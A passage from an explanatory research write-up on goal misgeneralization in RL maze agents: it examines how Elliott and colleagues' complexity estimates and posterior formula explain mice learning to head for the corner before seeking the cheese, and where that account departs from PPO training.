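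The estimates may explain why a learner that favours simple rules would not settle on "go to the cheese" straight away. For this network, seeking the cheese seems to be considerably more complex than heading for the corner. This is probably because a mouse heading for the corner can mostly rely on its own position, whereas a mouse seeking the cheese always has to compare its position with the cheese's.

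The lowest share in this experiment, 40 percent, is four times the share that was enough for PPO in the walled mazes. The mice therefore had plenty of evidence against the corner, and most of them headed there early in training but later stopped. The experiment shows that a network can adopt a proxy early even when contrary evidence is common. The claim that the network would keep the proxy if such evidence were rare is extrapolated from the formula.

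Within the range tested, the share of episodes with the cheese away from the corner affected which stages the mice went through. At a discount factor of 0.99, mice trained with shares of 60 or 70 percent skipped the corner-seeking stage. At 0.98, some of the mice trained with a 70 percent share skipped it. This fits the trade-off, because heading for the corner loses more reward the more often the cheese is elsewhere.

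The timing of the first transition fits less well. Elliott and colleagues expected a larger share to increase the incentive to leave the first stage. But their fitted formula for when the mice moved from the first stage to the second is

$$-180.2+687.9\,\alpha+\frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

updates, so a larger share delayed the move. At a discount factor of 0.98, raising the share from 40 to 60 percent delays it from about 850 updates to about 990. The formula can only describe mice that entered the second stage, so it leaves out those that skipped it.

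A few mice also showed an intermediate stage in which they took the best route unless the cheese was on one particular side of them. For instance, a mouse might go to cheese on its left but never move right. The trade-off therefore doesn't have to produce a single switch from going to the corner to going to the cheese. Training could instead pass through several partly correct policies, each more complex than the last. That would fit the results from the walled mazes, where the mice succeeded with some cheese positions before others.

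### How far to trust the complexity estimates

Elliott and colleagues can't calculate λ exactly for a network of this size, so they estimate it. They start from the trained parameters and take thousands of small, noisy steps, with a constant pull back towards the start. They record how much the average regret rises along the way and multiply the rise by 1,000. They chose this factor, the step size and the strength of the pull.

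An estimate of 328 therefore means that regret rose by about 0.33, when no return can exceed 1. That is a large rise, whereas the definition of λ concerns arbitrarily small ones. The limit on regret could also bias the estimates. A mouse in the first stage already misses much of the cheese, so it has less return left to lose, and its policy could get a low estimate for that reason alone.

Elliott and colleagues recognize this sort of problem. They note that regret, unlike the usual measure of error in supervised learning, has an upper limit, and that with bad settings the noisy steps can end up among policies no better than a generic one. They chose their settings to avoid this. They also tested whether the estimates are a linear function of regret, and 23 runs gave strong evidence against it (p ≈ 0.0001), but the upper limit on regret could still produce a curved relationship.

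A better check used only situations with the cheese in the corner. Mice in the second and third stages both behave perfectly there, so they have the same return to lose. The estimate still often spiked or changed slope suddenly at the transition between the two stages. This suggests a change inside the network that wasn't visible in its behaviour in those situations. However, these estimates varied much more, both between mice and within a stage, so they are weak evidence about how much more complex seeking the cheese is.

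The overall size of the network's parameters rose steadily, without steps, so the estimates do not simply track parameter size. Later in the second and third stages, the estimates also drifted down while the mice's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network learning simpler ways to carry out the same policy.

### A Bayesian learner and PPO

REINFORCE, the algorithm in this experiment, and PPO both adjust a single network in small steps rather than weighing all possible policies against each other. Either can stay at a poor policy because no small step improves it, even if a much better policy exists. Elliott and colleagues say that how their posterior relates to this kind of training is an open problem. They respond with empirical evidence that training in the grid showed the level stretches, sudden drops in regret and rising complexity that the theory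 predicts.

That agreement covers the order of events but not their timing. By a rough calculation, a mouse in the second stage misses randomly placed cheese about 71 percent of the time, which gives an average regret of around 0.37 at a share of 60 percent. With the estimated complexity difference of about 200, the formula gives a switch to the third stage at about 4,600 episodes, or half of one update. In the run that Elliott and colleagues plot, the mouse was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates, or at least 19 million episodes.

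Part of this mismatch comes from the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policies are best, but it makes regret ten times larger, which makes the switch happen about ten times sooner. The episode counts in the toy example therefore can't be used to predict how long a real agent needs.

The proportions are easier to test. If the share fell from 60 to 10 percent, the mice should leave the corner-seeking stage after slightly more than six times as many episodes. A full run took about three hours on one graphics card, so this test would be practical. But a weak learning signal should also cause roughly proportional delays, so the result would be weak evidence about complexity. A more specific test would use Cheese on a Dish, where domain randomization was more prone to failure when the dish was more visible. An experimenter could estimate λ for dish-seeking and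 cheese-seeking at each level of visibility, and check whether the share that the mice need rises with the difference between the two estimates.

The same game shows that a proxy need not be simpler than the intended goal. If the network received exactly one input grid for the dish and one for the cheese, the two goals would differ only in which grid they used and should be equally complex. The complexity term would then cancel, and even rare levels with the cheese off the dish would make training favour the cheese fairly soon. If an agent still went to the dish after long training, this trade-off couldn't explain why.

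The theorem also has conditions that a proxy policy may not meet. The formula applies to a policy that no small change in the parameters can improve. It is doubtful that always running to the corner meets this condition, because a slightly higher chance of turning towards displaced cheese might raise the mouse's return. A suboptimal policy must also satisfy a condition on how noisy the regret estimates are around it, which Elliott and colleagues establish for optimal policies but not for corner-running ones. They also require that an optimal policy almost always gets the best possible return. This holds in the cheese grid, where moves have predictable results, but it could fail in a game like Monster Gridworld, where the monsters sometimes move twice at random. They acknowledge that a different choice of φ can delay or remove a switch.

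If the theory carries over to ordinary training, a designer could try to make the intended policy more favourable by changing the mix of levels. Elliott and colleagues propose measuring how the posterior responds to small changes in the mix and adjusting the training levels accordingly. They did not try this proposal, though they compare it with regret-based training.

A correct account of complexity would still not cover exploration, which matters because mice that had settled on the corner seldom reached displaced cheese by luck. The generalized posterior treats untried behaviour very differently from PPO. Elliott and colleagues estimate a policy's regret from episodes that another policy produced, weighting the regret in each episode by how much more likely the policy being judged was to act that way. Suppose that a corner-running mouse takes the turning to the cheese in one episode out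 of 100, and that the policy being judged always takes it. Ninety-nine episodes then get a weight of zero, and the remaining one gets a weight of about 100. Until that episode occurs, the estimated regret of the untried policy is zero, whether the policy is good or bad, so the idealized learner treats it as optimal. PPO gives no such advantage to a turning that the mouse never takes, and the mouse could keep running to the corner long after the formula favours going to the cheese.
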